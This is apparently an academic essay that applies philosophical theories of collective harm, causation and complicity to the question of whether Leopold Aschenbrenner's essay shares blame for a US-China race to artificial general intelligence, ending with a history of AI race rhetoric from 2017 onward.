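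The strength of a policy can vary by small amounts, since a budget can be any size. But Budolfson gives a reason to doubt that small pressures always change such quantities. He says American ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, so a one-cent change in price would hardly alter the size of their herds. A government department that bases each budget on the previous one might be just as unresponsive. Hedden replies that, over the years, lower profits discourage new ranchers and move investment elsewhere. Similarly, an essay that doesn't change this year's budget might still draw people and money into a race.

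The defence that there were already more than enough texts about China and AI is weakest on the form the policy took, because those texts called for different things. A hundred calls for more American chip factories add nothing to the number of calls for locking down the AI laboratories and bringing in the intelligence agencies. If only three or four influential texts made Aschenbrenner's particular case, then only those count when we ask whether his essay was needed for the policy to take that form.

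### If someone else would have written it

The defence is stronger if someone else was about to publish nearly the same essay, because that essay would have had much the same effect on the timing, strength and form of the policy. This is pre-emption, and Venkatesh argues that expected difference can't explain what is wrong with such acts.

He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, gets a job offer to develop chemical weapons, which he thinks nobody should do. He learns that if he refuses, another scientist will take the job and do equivalent work. Whoever takes the job will have a large effect on the development of chemical weapons, so George's contribution would not be too small to matter. But because someone is certain to fill the job, his accepting it makes no expected difference. Likewise, an essay could have enormous influence even if writing it made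 no expected difference.

Replacement is often only partial. Venkatesh describes a scheme in which firms need permits to emit carbon. If you burn less, your suppliers buy fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones and emit the carbon instead. But some emissions need no permit, so saving a tonne probably still cuts the total, though by less than a tonne. Essays can also be partly replaced. Suppose Aschenbrenner's had an expected harm of 10 units compared with nobody writing anything like it. If there was an 80 per cent chance of a substitute that would do nine-tenths as much harm, the expected harm without his essay would still be 7.2 units, so his essay added 2.8. In general, the expected difference an essay makes is the gap between its harm and the expected harm of what would have appeared instead.

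That gap includes any difference in timing. If the substitute would have appeared three months later, Aschenbrenner's essay might have brought the policy forward by up to three months, causing harm of up to a quarter of V. The author can also do less harm than the substitute would have done. Venkatesh notes that George's rival might have pursued more dangerous research than George would. Similarly, a different essayist might have urged the same race but left out Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should use its lead to make AI safe.

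George knows that someone else would take his job because vacancies attract applicants. No one advertises a vacancy for writing a book-length essay on superintelligence, so there isn't the same reason to think someone else would have written one.

Many people will think that George does something wrong even if a replacement is ready to take his place. The expected difference he makes can't explain why. In her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky rejects the assumption behind the puzzle and argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

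## The view that contributing counts even when it changes nothing

The idea that people can share the blame for an outcome they did not affect is older than Nefsky's dissertation. Derek Parfit defended a version of it in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and courts had long needed one for cases in which two careless people caused the same damage. If some version is right, Aschenbrenner could share the blame for an AI race that would have gone the same way without him. Someone defending him would then have to argue that his essay did not contribute to the race, or not in a way that matters.

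### Parfit's sets of acts

Parfit discusses a case like that of the two gunmen who happen to shoot the same man at once, and thinks both act wrongly. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. His principle doesn't require the gunmen to have agreed, so it could also apply to authors who have never met.

This view needs a way to tell which acts belong to the set. If the two gunmen and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit answers that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. The two gunmen meet that condition without Astaire, so he isn't part of the group.

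This rule is hard to apply when there are more contributors than necessary. Suppose 40 loads of waste are enough to drown Robinson, and 51 people, including Tom, each shovel in one load. Robinson would have survived only if at least twelve of them had stayed at home. Any twelve would do, so there are many smallest groups and no reason to single out one group as his killers. We could repair the rule by including everyone who belongs to any smallest group, which means all 51. Similarly, if a race needs 50 influential texts and 120 appear, 71 authors would have had to stay silent to prevent it, and the repaired rule includes all 120.

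The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren have a simpler rule, which Nefsky (2023) describes and rejects in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. Under this rule, you take part in a harm if you add to something that causes the harm once there is enough of it, such as the water around Robinson's island. Nefsky imagines a villain who opens the locks of a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You slip into the water to rescue him, and your body raises the level by an amount that could not affect him. By the rule, you have taken part in the harm, and this is a moral reason to stay on the bank, even if the reason to save the man outweighs it.

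The rule would have the same problem with essays. If what accumulates is public talk of a race with China, the rule would count an article warning against the race as a contribution too. Nefsky suspects that such rules seem plausible only because we tacitly assume that every addition helps bring about the harm.

### The merged fires

Law students learn this problem through a case in which two careless people each start a fire. The fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the loss, so the homeowner could recover nothing from either. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law for judges, addresses such cases in section 27 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, which counts each of several acts as a factual cause if each would have been enough to cause the harm at that time without the others.

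One essay would not be enough to start an AI race, so a critic of Aschenbrenner needs a broader test of causation. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed one in 1985, in a definition that Barry and Øverland quote. On his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. So an act is a cause if it belongs to a group of things that really happened and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without the act. Tom passes because his load and 39 others would flood the island, and the 39 alone would not. Each of the other 50 shovellers passes for the same reason. An essay passes if it and 49 other texts were enough for a race, and the 49 alone were not.

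The Restatement's commentary on section 27 reaches a similar result. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a parked car and send it over a cliff, though the weight of any two would have been enough. Each counts as a cause even though none of them intends a death, whereas the person who joins in pushing the car in Sinnott-Armstrong's example does.

Barry and Øverland think the NESS test counts too many people as contributors. In their example, Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window, and Bill's rock breaks it a moment before Ben's flies through the hole. They say that Ben passes the test although he plainly did not help to break the window. Wright's supporters have a good reply. Ben's throw would have been enough only if the glass had still been there when his rock arrived, and it wasn't. But this reply makes the test depend on the order of events, so to apply it to Aschenbrenner's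 essay, we need to know whether officials were still undecided when the essay reached them.

The test is also very easy to pass. If pressure for a race can build up by tiny amounts, some set of speeches and articles will be just short of enough to cause the race until one angry social media post is added, and the post will then count as a cause. Section 36 of the Restatement exempts people from liability if their negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes under section 27. The exemption covers only surplus causes, so it doesn't protect someone whose tiny act was necessary for the harm.

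This gives some legal support to an author who says that his part was too small to matter, but it does not define "trivial". Philosophers of war have the same difficulty. Some accept that civilians contribute to unjust wars by voting for them, making munitions or writing propaganda articles, but think that these contributions are usually too small or too remote to make the civilians legitimate targets. *Causal contribution in war* criticizes them for having no theory of causal contribution to support this. Someone who calls Aschenbrenner's essay trivial also needs to say what they are comparing it with. It may have been trivial compared with a president's decision, but not compared with an ordinary newspaper column about China.

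Barry and Øverland cite evidence that the law sometimes excuses a person when the other sufficient cause was a natural event, as when lightning starts the second fire. A defender of Aschenbrenner could hardly call leaps in AI capability natural events, since companies work hard to bring them about.

### The chance of being among the actual causes

Barry and Øverland instead base their account on the causes that actually did the damage. If the 51 people shovel one after another, the first 40 drown Robinson and the last 11 do not contribute. If they all shovel at once from the same distance, each contributes, and about 78 per cent of each load does the flooding.

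This lets us work out afterwards who killed Robinson, but Tom needs to know beforehand whether he should shovel. Barry and Øverland say he has a reason not to, which they call an overdetermination-based constraint. In their view, its strength depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be among those who bring it about. If 40 loads are needed and 41 people shovel, his chance is 40 in 41. With 51 people it falls to 40 in 51, and if one load were enough it would be 1 in 51.

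This chance can be very different from an author's chance of tipping a decision. Suppose he knows that exactly 120 other texts will appear, that 50 are enough and that his own is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. He has no chance of changing whether the policy is adopted, but he has a 50 in 121 chance, about 41 per cent, of being among the authors who bring it about. If Barry and Øverland are right, the number of other hawks weakens Aschenbrenner's reason to hold back without removing it.

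They accept that the reason is weaker than the ordinary one against harming people. Tom may shovel his waste into the lake if that is the only way to save someone else from drowning, but not just to help Alice tidy her garden. He could not kill Robinson to save that person if Robinson would otherwise live. If Tom is digging for precious stones, he must share the proceeds with Robinson or his relatives, even if he was unlikely to be one of the killers. If he turns out to be one of them, he has no claim to the proceeds and also owes compensation. By this reasoning, an author who made money from calling for a race would owe some of it to the people the race harmed.

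But Barry and Øverland limit their account to conduct that does harm through an unbroken causal process, as when a driver hits a pedestrian, and set aside conduct that merely enables or facilitates harm. An essay works by persuading people who then decide for themselves, and it isn't obvious whether this counts as doing harm or only enabling it. We would usually blame someone who talked a neighbour into shovelling waste at Robinson's island, so the account could probably be extended to persuasion, but the extension would need its own argument.

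A reply, *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), objects to basing the constraint on causation at all. One problem is that some people know they will not be among the actual causes. If 67 people buy chickens from Kagan's butcher, who orders 25 at a time, the last 17 buyers contribute to no order, so the constraint gives them no reason to refrain. If only 24 people buy, it gives none of them a reason. Yet many of us think there is always something wrong with buying factory-farmed meat or voting for an evil politician. Barry and Øverland can accept this result because they allow that an act may be wrong for some other reason.

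The reply also argues that the constraint is too easily outweighed, which is roughly the complaint Barry and Øverland make about Kagan. If the chance of being among the actual causes is small, an ordinary benefit could justify taking that chance. Aschenbrenner thought the benefits of his advice were enormous, so a constraint of this kind would have done little to deter him.

The reply's hardest question is why it should matter whether you are among the actual causes. Perhaps Tom's waste makes Robinson drown a few minutes earlier, which would be a good reason not to shovel it. But suppose Mary goes for a joyride in the desert, and her exhaust eventually makes countless people in a drought thirstier by an amount too small for any of them to notice. It is much less clear that a contribution like hers matters.

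An essay that only changed the wording of a speech would be like Mary's joyride. An essay that brought a policy forward by a week would be more like Tom's shovelling, but it would have made a difference, so a critic could blame its author without Barry and Øverland's account. Their account matters most when a contribution is real but changes nothing anyone cares about, and in those cases it is also hardest to explain why the contribution should count.

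### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky tries to say which contributions matter. She thinks many people believe that one can help without making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who votes for Hillary Clinton to keep Donald Trump out of the White House. This voter thinks her vote makes a little progress towards that goal, but she doesn't expect it to decide the election. Nefsky adds that not every cause helps, since some causes are superfluous.

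In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo repeats her example of a superfluous cause. A driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but she puts in more money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason she gets no ticket, but it is useless because she wouldn't get a ticket without it either.

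On Nefsky's condition, an act could help to bring about an outcome if it could be among the causes and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act that way. She writes mostly about good outcomes, but the condition also fits harms. Aschenbrenner's essay could have helped to bring about an AGI race if texts like it were among the causes, and if in June 2024 the race might still not have happened, partly because too few people were calling for it. The essay could meet this condition even if the race would have happened without it.

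She also argues that our duties in these cases are "imperfect", a term from Kant, meaning that we must refrain from driving and flying often enough, but not on every occasion. She therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that the Sunday drive isn't wrong, but denies that this shows there is no duty. Her account suits habits better than single acts. Aschenbrenner's book-length call for a race was a single act, so we can't ask whether he held back often enough, unless we also count his interviews and private meetings.

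Fanciullo tests the theory on an example of Parfit's. Ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share the water equally among the sufferers. One pint gives each sufferer an extra drop, which nobody would notice. Nefsky thinks you have a reason to add your pint, because there might not be enough pints to relieve the thirst.

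Suppose that there are no other donors, only a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding your pint seems pointless to Fanciullo, although the odds are the same as before. Nefsky could reply that if the relief failed, it wouldn't be for lack of *acts*, since a machine doesn't act. But if we replace the one machine with 9,999, each as likely to release a pint as one of the donors was, the same reply implies that you have no reason to add yours. Fanciullo finds this implausible, especially if everyone else on Earth is in the desert and will die without the water.

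In Fanciullo's last case, the other donors are human but selfish. They mean to keep their water, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may well fall and spill it into the cart. Spilling water is an act, even when accidental, so on Nefsky's account you have as much reason to contribute as you would alongside willing donors. Fanciullo finds it less plausible that you have this reason here than in the original case. He suggests that the other donors' intentions are what matters, and that Nefsky can't explain why.

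He admits that these are appeals to intuition. They weaken the view less in Aschenbrenner's case, because the other people calling for a race were doing it on purpose. The example of the machine that releases everything or nothing is a bigger problem for the view. If leaps in AI capability alone were going to determine whether governments raced, the essay was like one pint beside that machine, and it is hard to see how it could have helped cause the race.

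Nefsky objects that an expected difference is often so small that a minor convenience outweighs it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, replies that the same is true of helping. On Nefsky's own view, a reason to help is weaker when the contribution is small and when the outcome is close to settled either way. A government can shut down factory farms by law, so one shopper who avoids chicken has a small chance of making a small contribution to ending them. Nefsky could insist that any useful contribution, however small, gives us a strong reason, but Asker answers that Kagan could then say the same about any chance of making a difference. This seems right, and it means that helping gives a critic of Aschenbrenner little more weight than expected difference did. As Asker accepts, helping does have one advantage, which is that it can apply even where there is no threshold.

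Asker also notices that it matters why an outcome is nearly certain. If it is nearly certain because so many people are likely to contribute, one more contribution is quite likely to help, as long as the matter is still open. A contribution is unlikely to help if something else has almost guaranteed the outcome. So the bipartisan talk about China may not excuse Aschenbrenner, since it could make his essay more likely to have played a part. He would have a better excuse if the race was coming for reasons other than what people wrote.

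### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that acts in these cases do make some difference. Crossing a lawn may not change whether the grass dies, but it brings the grass closer to dying. In his terms, it makes that outcome more "secure". He thinks you have a reason not to act if the harm might or might not occur and your act would bring it closer to happening. These conditions can hold even if the harm will in fact occur whatever you do.

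Suppose again that a race needs 50 influential texts. If 119 appear, 70 of them would have to be missing to prevent the race. If Aschenbrenner's essay makes it 120, 71 would have to be missing. The race happens either way, but his essay makes it slightly harder to prevent.

A sceptic can object that the extra step matters only if it affects what happens to people. If people later try to stop the race and narrowly fail, the step matters a great deal, but then the essay has made an ordinary difference. If nobody ever comes close to stopping the race, the people at risk are no worse off because of the step. Gunnemyr can answer that people's reasons don't depend only on how things turn out, since someone deciding whether to cross a lawn is choosing whether to push it towards ruin. This is a good answer about what to do beforehand, but it is less convincing about what an author owes the victims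 afterwards.

Much also depends on which possibilities we take seriously, a range Gunnemyr calls the "relevant possibility horizon". If we treat it as a real possibility that Washington would have lost interest in AGI, the essay made the race more secure, but if we treat everything other people did as fixed, the race was already as secure as it could be. Gunnemyr thinks these two perspectives explain why our intuitions conflict, and that the one that gives us a reason to contribute or refrain is often the more correct.

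Gunnemyr adds that a person is blameworthy for an outcome if and only if a "poor quality of will" in relation to that outcome was one of its causes. So even if the essay helped to cause the race, he would blame Aschenbrenner for it only if something like indifference to the race's dangers lay behind the essay.

### When the race was already certain

An outcome can be certain because it has already happened. If the United States and China were already in an AGI race when the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner was like Tom arriving after Robinson had drowned. In that case, none of these accounts could imply that he helped start the race, because a cause must come before its effect.

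The accounts disagree about a race that had not begun but was bound to. If it was bound to begin because enough other people were calling for it, the essay still passes the NESS test and belongs to Parfit's set, at least under the repaired rule. Barry and Øverland would give Aschenbrenner a reason to hold back in proportion to the chance that his essay would be among the texts that brought the race about. Gunnemyr would too, provided we take seriously the possibility that the other calls would have failed.

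Something else may have made the race inevitable, such as a Chinese model that would have provoked Washington whatever anyone wrote. If the texts would also have been enough to start the race without it, they are like the second fire, and the essay passes the NESS test. If they wouldn't, and the model would have been enough without them, they fail the test, as Astaire does. Barry and Øverland would also ask whether the texts helped cause the race or the model caused it before they could.

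Nefsky's account does not cover the essay in either case, because nothing can help to bring about what is already guaranteed. She considers this a strength. If Bill Gates had set up a perfectly reliable machine to fill the desert cart however many people donated, she thinks your reason to donate should be weaker than it would be without the machine, or should disappear. Some people feel they should still not take part in an inevitable harm, and she sometimes feels this herself, as in the case of Parfit's last torturer, who turns up the current when the full agony is coming anyway. But she regards this as a separate problem, the one raised by George's chemical weapons job, and says a theory of helping needn't solve it.

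The defence of Aschenbrenner raises the problem that Nefsky sets aside. She can answer someone who says that one essay among many is useless. But if someone can show that the race was inevitable, her only reply is that an author who did not know this would still have had a reason to hold back, because for all he knew, his essay could help bring it about.

Nefsky's view of climate change suggests that the critics' opponents can rarely rely on this exception in full. Some serious harm from warming is now certain, but how much worse it gets still depends on what people do, so she treats the case as open. In June 2024, competition with China over chips and military AI was certain to continue. But it may still have been open whether the US and Chinese governments would also race to AGI, and how recklessly. If so, Aschenbrenner's essay could have helped to determine the outcome, even on Nefsky's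 account.

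## The view that blame depends on the author's aims and expectations

Nefsky's reply to someone who can show that the race was inevitable depends on what Aschenbrenner knew when he published the essay. Many people think blame always depends on what a person was trying to do, the harm he foresaw and the projects he joined, and that it is luck whether his act turned out to be necessary for the harm. If they are right, evidence that Washington would have raced anyway has very little bearing on how much blame Aschenbrenner deserves.

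### Two authors and one text

Suppose Nora and Iris live in two similar countries and have never heard of each other. By coincidence they publish the same essay, word for word, urging their governments to race to superintelligence, and they hope for the same result. Each country's president reads the essay and launches a programme that goes badly. Nora's president would not have launched hers without the essay. Iris's president would have launched hers anyway, because an adviser had written a memo making the same case and was going to deliver it the next morning. Neither author could have known what the other people in the story were about to do.

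Under the but-for test, only Nora is to blame for her country's programme. But it is hard to believe that Iris behaved any better, since both women did the same thing for the same reasons and on the same evidence. *The Problem of Moral Luck* states the principle behind this thought, that the degree of blame a person deserves can't depend on anything outside her control. Its examples are two drivers, only one of whom kills someone, and two judges, only one of whom ends up taking a bribe. If the principle is true, the two drivers are equally to blame, as are the two judges, and so are Nora and Iris, whose cases differ only in what an adviser had in his briefcase.

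Few people consistently judge blame by aims and expectations. The science magazine Nautilus describes two roommates who drive home equally drunk. One kills a pedestrian and the other meets nobody. The law punishes the first much more harshly, and people typically feel that he is more to blame. This feeling has some merit. The people harmed in Nora's country can truthfully tell her that they would have been safe if she had kept quiet, and it would be strange if that didn't trouble her more than it can trouble Iris, given the memo.

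One way to respect both intuitions is to separate what people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives Michael Zimmerman's version, in which a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one isn't, though both are equally blameworthy. Similarly, Nora is responsible for a disastrous programme and Iris may not be, but they are equally blameworthy.

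This is awkward for the defence of Aschenbrenner. Even if the defence is right that the essay adds no blame for the race, he could be just as blameworthy as someone whose essay had started the race on its own. The defence would have changed the description of what he did wrong without making him any less guilty.

The principle about control is hard to apply consistently, however. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes Thomas Nagel's four kinds of luck. The memo is an example of resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out. Luck also affects the circumstances people face, the characters they have and the causes that shape their choices. Aschenbrenner might never have written the essay if he hadn't worked at OpenAI. If no kind of luck can affect blame, it may be that nobody can be blamed for anything. People who discount the memo have to explain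 why they don't also discount his career. They can answer that we blame people for the choices they made, however they came to face them. That answer seems good enough for Nora and Iris, who made the same choice.

### Taking part in what a group does

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) makes the bolder claim that people can be answerable for what a whole group does. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 1,000 planes carrying 8,000 crewmen probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night, and 999 planes would have killed just as many. So each crewman could say he made no difference, and if that were an excuse, none of them would be accountable.

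Kutz thinks accountability depends on a "participatory intention", an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". She repeats his example of a picnic for which one person buys the wine and another the cheese. Each can say "we did it" because each bought their item for the picnic, even though neither purchase is itself a picnic. In Kutz's chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, taking part is only a "threshold condition" that makes someone accountable in some form, without determining how accountable they are.

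People in large organisations often say they only did their own small job. Kutz discusses Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department. She works on a technology that will probably end up in weapons, but says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz's reply relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She asks instead whether a person's account of her professional role is coherent, given the institution she works for. That test may be better for judging Miriam, but it is harder to apply to an author who works for neither the government nor a laboratory.

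### Whether separate authors share a project

A columnist who writes about Chinese chips only to fill a page isn't trying to do his part in an AI race. Aschenbrenner is a harder case. In his last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he says the smartest people in the field have converged on a view he calls "AGI Realism". Its tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". He thinks perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and he hopes some will take it as "a solemn call to duty". This sounds a lot like an invitation to a joint project.

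Other people certainly took up the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national programme, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto". But a later report can show only that other people came to want the same thing, not that he was acting with them in June 2024, since people can share an opinion with strangers without acting together.

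Even if the American advocates formed a group, their project was for the United States to build superintelligence first, and Chinese planners had no part in it. Neither side has to intend the race itself, since each intends to win. So Kutz's principle fits a reckless American programme better than it fits a decision in Beijing to respond, unless we count the response as a harm the advocates caused together.

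Nefsky also objects that if adding a pint to the desert cart is useless, it is unclear why it should count as doing my part in relieving the thirst. If it counts because it expresses concern, I could express that concern with a banner and keep my water. She is disputing the claim that taking part gives people a reason to act, so Kutz may still be right about blame afterwards. But her objection does apply to an author who regards his essay as his part in a shared effort, because he can hardly also regard it as useless to that effort.

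### Whether blame still needs a cause

The philosopher Björn Petersson objects that Kutz gives up on causation too quickly. A Dresden crewman may be right that the city would have burned without him, but Petersson denies that this shows he didn't help to burn it. As with the two rocks that broke a window, either something can be a cause without being necessary, or each plane made a difference to the pattern of the damage. Petersson claims only that no crewman can rule himself out as a cause by pointing out that there were plenty of other planes. He doesn't treat every influence on the pattern of the damage as a cause. If he did, a mother whose letter was in a pilot's pocket might count as having helped to bomb Dresden.

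He adds that a small share of a harm can be terrible in itself. If we divided the 35,000 deaths equally among the 8,000 crewmen, each man's share would be more than four deaths.

Petersson also argues that intentions can't replace causal involvement in deciding whom to blame. The cod stock off Newfoundland would almost certainly have collapsed even with one trawler fewer, and the fishermen had no joint project. If blame required either a shared project or a catch that made the difference, we could blame none of them, and we could not even say which people to consider. We can at least identify those people by asking who was causally involved.

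Petersson's most vivid example, taken from a television sketch, is a blind young neo-Nazi whose mother secretly replaces his swastika badges with innocent symbols. Suppose he joins a violent march and the cheerful badges calm the crowd a little. He has the same intentions as the other marchers, and we should blame him for trying, but Petersson thinks it absurd to blame him for the violence. If Aschenbrenner's essay had alarmed officials so much that they opened talks with Beijing and slowed the race, critics could still blame him for urging a race, but it would be just as absurd to blame him for the race itself.

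In *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, Atenasio (2018) makes the related complaint that the leading theories based on intentions give no compelling reason why taking part should make someone responsible for what other members do. Petersson's requirement seems right for blame for the race itself, and it is much easier for a critic to meet than the but-for test. If officials read the essay and acted partly because of it, Aschenbrenner was causally involved, even if something else would have led them to act a month later. Petersson then lets intentions count towards the separate question of how much blame he deserves.

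### Writing to persuade and pleading redundancy

Aschenbrenner's announcement of the essay on his own website began, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." An author who believes this doesn't think he is adding a 120th text to 119 others with the same message. His defenders have to say that the message was already everywhere, which contradicts his own reason for publishing.

He wrote to change policy, so at most he can say that he hoped to change it and failed, which puts him in the same position as Iris, or as a gunman who missed. People can hope for something without expecting it, as when they sign a petition they have little confidence in. But signing takes a few seconds, and someone with only a faint hope would be unlikely to write a 165-page series.

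Aschenbrenner thought an American government AGI programme was inevitable, but he also wanted it to come sooner. In *The Project*, the chapter after the one on China, he predicts that the government will be running some kind of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, and he says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He could therefore say that he was forecasting the race, which is a better answer than the one his defenders give him. But the same chapter lists what he thought was still open, including when the government would step in, which allies would join and whether the programme would be competent. On timing, he writes that "earlier seems better". His model is the atomic bomb, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought slow officials had delayed by at least a year, even after Einstein's letter to the president. If the essay sped up the programme, it made a difference, and even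 if it didn't, Aschenbrenner had tried to speed it up.

The tension disappears if the author wrote for some other reason. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time his essay came out (Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). If he mainly wanted investors to notice him, he didn't need Washington to listen, and he could consistently claim that the essay was redundant. But that motive would hardly help him on a view that judges people by their aims. It is also speculative. The detail in his policy chapters suggests that he cared about policy, and people can sincerely believe things that benefit them financially.

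### Hoping to change one thing

A more modest author might think that the race is settled and hope to influence only one part of it, without being to blame for the race itself. For Aschenbrenner that part would be security at the AI laboratories. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he says that improving it may be the most important thing to do now, because the laboratories would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He expects the government to impose a crackdown eventually and thinks that starting early would be less painful.

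This position is coherent and answers the charge of inconsistency. It may also earn him some credit, since better security would make it harder for China to catch up by theft, and so might keep the race from becoming close. But security was only one of his recommendations, and his argument for it depends on the race. He says laboratories should accept the burdens of secrecy because the United States would otherwise lose its lead. An official persuaded by that argument would also be persuaded that the United States is in a race, so "I only wrote about security" is close to Miriam's "I only work in the lab".

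The race may also not have been settled when Aschenbrenner wrote. He says the "saving grace" on security is that the Chinese Communist Party has probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. If so, publicly arguing that superintelligence will decide who dominates the world risked alerting the Party. He could reply that leaps in AI capability would alert Beijing anyway. That prediction may be right, but he had reason to worry about being wrong.

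### The author who thinks racing prevents something worse

The discussion so far has assumed that an author ought not to want the race. But Aschenbrenner seems to have sincerely believed that an American lead would prevent both a permanent dictatorship and a reckless scramble. He knew the race would be dangerous, and warned in Situational Awareness that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" and that there was a real chance of a world war. But people aren't always to blame for harm they foresee. A surgeon foresees that an operation may kill her patient, and we don't blame her if she had good reason to think he would die without it.

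On this view, sincerity matters a lot. A cynic who published the same text to win a government contract would deserve far more blame than a sincere author, even if the effects were the same. If Nora's belief was sincere and reasonable, she may deserve no blame at all, even though her essay was decisive. This view is therefore sometimes more lenient than one that judges authors by results.

Aschenbrenner could still be blamed for carelessness. An author who asks a government to take such risks should check with unusual care whether the alternative is worse. Aschenbrenner admitted that he had "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong. He defended his pessimism about treaties by contrasting AI with the arms agreements of the 1980s, under which cheating gained little because each superpower kept thousands of warheads. He also wanted to offer other countries a share of the benefits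 if they gave up their own superintelligence programmes. That is more care than many hawks take. But he was much less careful about whether calls for American victory might themselves bring China into the race, and his assumption on this point is the one his critics most dispute.

If that was negligent, it was equally negligent whether or not anyone needed his essay. Sincerity also creates a duty that lasts after publication. An author who comes to believe that he was wrong about the alternative should tell the same audience, with similar energy. The fact that other people had also called for a race would not excuse his silence.

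## What was said about an AI race with China before June 2024

Whether a race to AGI was still open in June 2024 depends partly on what people in power had already said and done. The dates support the factual premise in the defence of Aschenbrenner. But most of the evidence concerns general competition over AI, and there is much less evidence of a race to AGI.

### China's plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants China to build a "first-mover advantage". The plan set goals for three dates.

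| Date | China's position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some technologies among the best in the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

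None of these goals is to build AGI. The council hoped for breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" and "autonomous intelligence" by 2030, but its goals include no date for machines to match people at most mental work. It wanted AI to modernise factories, help care for an ageing population, improve medicine and schools, help the authorities maintain "social stability" and strengthen national defence. Only one country can be the world's primary centre for AI, so this is a contest, but it has no fixed end because a country that loses the position can win it back, as countries do in carmaking.

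An American official could still find the plan alarming. The council wrote about "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" and sharing innovations between civilian and military users. In October 2018 Xi Jinping, China's leader, ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But the council also admitted that China lagged in core algorithms, high-end chips and skilled people. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans who fear China often mistake its ambitions for achievements, which is easy to do when reading a list of targets.

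The plan did not start the competition either. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. In March 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that machine learning would probably become a flashpoint in the two countries' competition over semiconductors.

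### The American record from 2017 to 2022

American fears of losing an AI race also date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the story of the race from 2017 to 2025 and argue that technology companies used it to win export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

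The earliest claim about a race to AGI in particular seems to have come from Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2017 he reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker published the story in April 2026, and its reporters discuss the article in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). When officials asked for his source, Altman answered, "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. One official who looked into the claim called it a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

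Altman was describing an AGI race in 2017, seven years before the essay, on behalf of the laboratory where Aschenbrenner later worked. But he spoke privately, so this wasn't public race rhetoric, and the officials who checked his claim didn't believe it. His failure to persuade them is poor evidence that nobody needed a more persuasive case in 2024, so the story helps the defence less than it seems to.

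Mark Zuckerberg made a different argument to the Senate in 2018, when he testified after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind. His argument was about companies, products and regulation, and it did not depend on one country reaching a decisive level of AI first.

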